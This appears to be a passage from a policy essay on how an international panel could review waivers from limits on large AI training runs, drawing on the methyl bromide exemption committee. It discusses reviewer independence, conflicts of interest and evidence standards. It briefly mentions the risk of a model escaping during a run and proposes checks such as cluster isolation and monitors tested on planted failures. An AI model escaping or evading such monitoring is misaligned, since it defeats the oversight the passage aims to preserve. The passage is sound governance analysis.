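This allows a quick start while leaving the final decision to people with more time to consider it. The first few decision-makers must still judge whether the model could escape or cause harm during those 14 days. If they cannot rule that out, they should refuse, because urgency does not make the run safer.

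### When reviewers lack independence or knowledge

Reviewers may be too close to the companies they assess. Many AI specialists work for the leading developers, hope to work for them or depend on their funding. A regulator may also be unable to refuse a request from its own government, especially in a one-party state such as China. The rewritten clause limits how many panel members can come from any one country, but it cannot remove these pressures entirely.

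The methyl bromide committee is a partial model. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* lists the interests its members have disclosed. One co-chair, Marta Pizano, discloses that she often works as a consultant for the agencies that implement the protocol. Members can withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict. In 2024 the committee had 18 members from 15 countries, none from Canada, the only country whose request it was reviewing.

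Disclosure helps outsiders judge a recommendation, but it doesn't make the reviewer impartial. A panel reviewing AI waivers would need further protections, such as fixed terms, funding that companies and governments cannot withdraw after an unwelcome decision, and a ban on members working for an applicant for some years after they leave. These rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Members who disagree should publish their reasons, since a single joint recommendation can hide a serious objection.

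Even an independent panel may not know enough to judge a waiver request. The methyl bromide reviewers can compare a farm with others that have switched to alternatives, and they use standard dose assumptions that the parties have approved. Nobody has comparable evidence about a model larger than any the panel has studied.

Finke considers asking an expert council to review the limits by estimating the likelihood of catastrophe, such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without them. States might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be. The alternative is to ask whether researchers have solved specific problems that the states chose in advance, like prize problems in mathematics. Those questions are easier to answer, but the list could miss a danger discovered later.

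When reviewing a single waiver, the panel could ask whether the cluster is isolated, whether the monitoring has caught planted failures in smaller models, and at what point the laboratory will stop training. The panel should also have its own computing power to repeat the laboratory's tests, so that it doesn't have to rely on the laboratory's results. If the panel still cannot tell whether the run is safe, paragraph 1 of the rewritten clause requires it to refuse the waiver.
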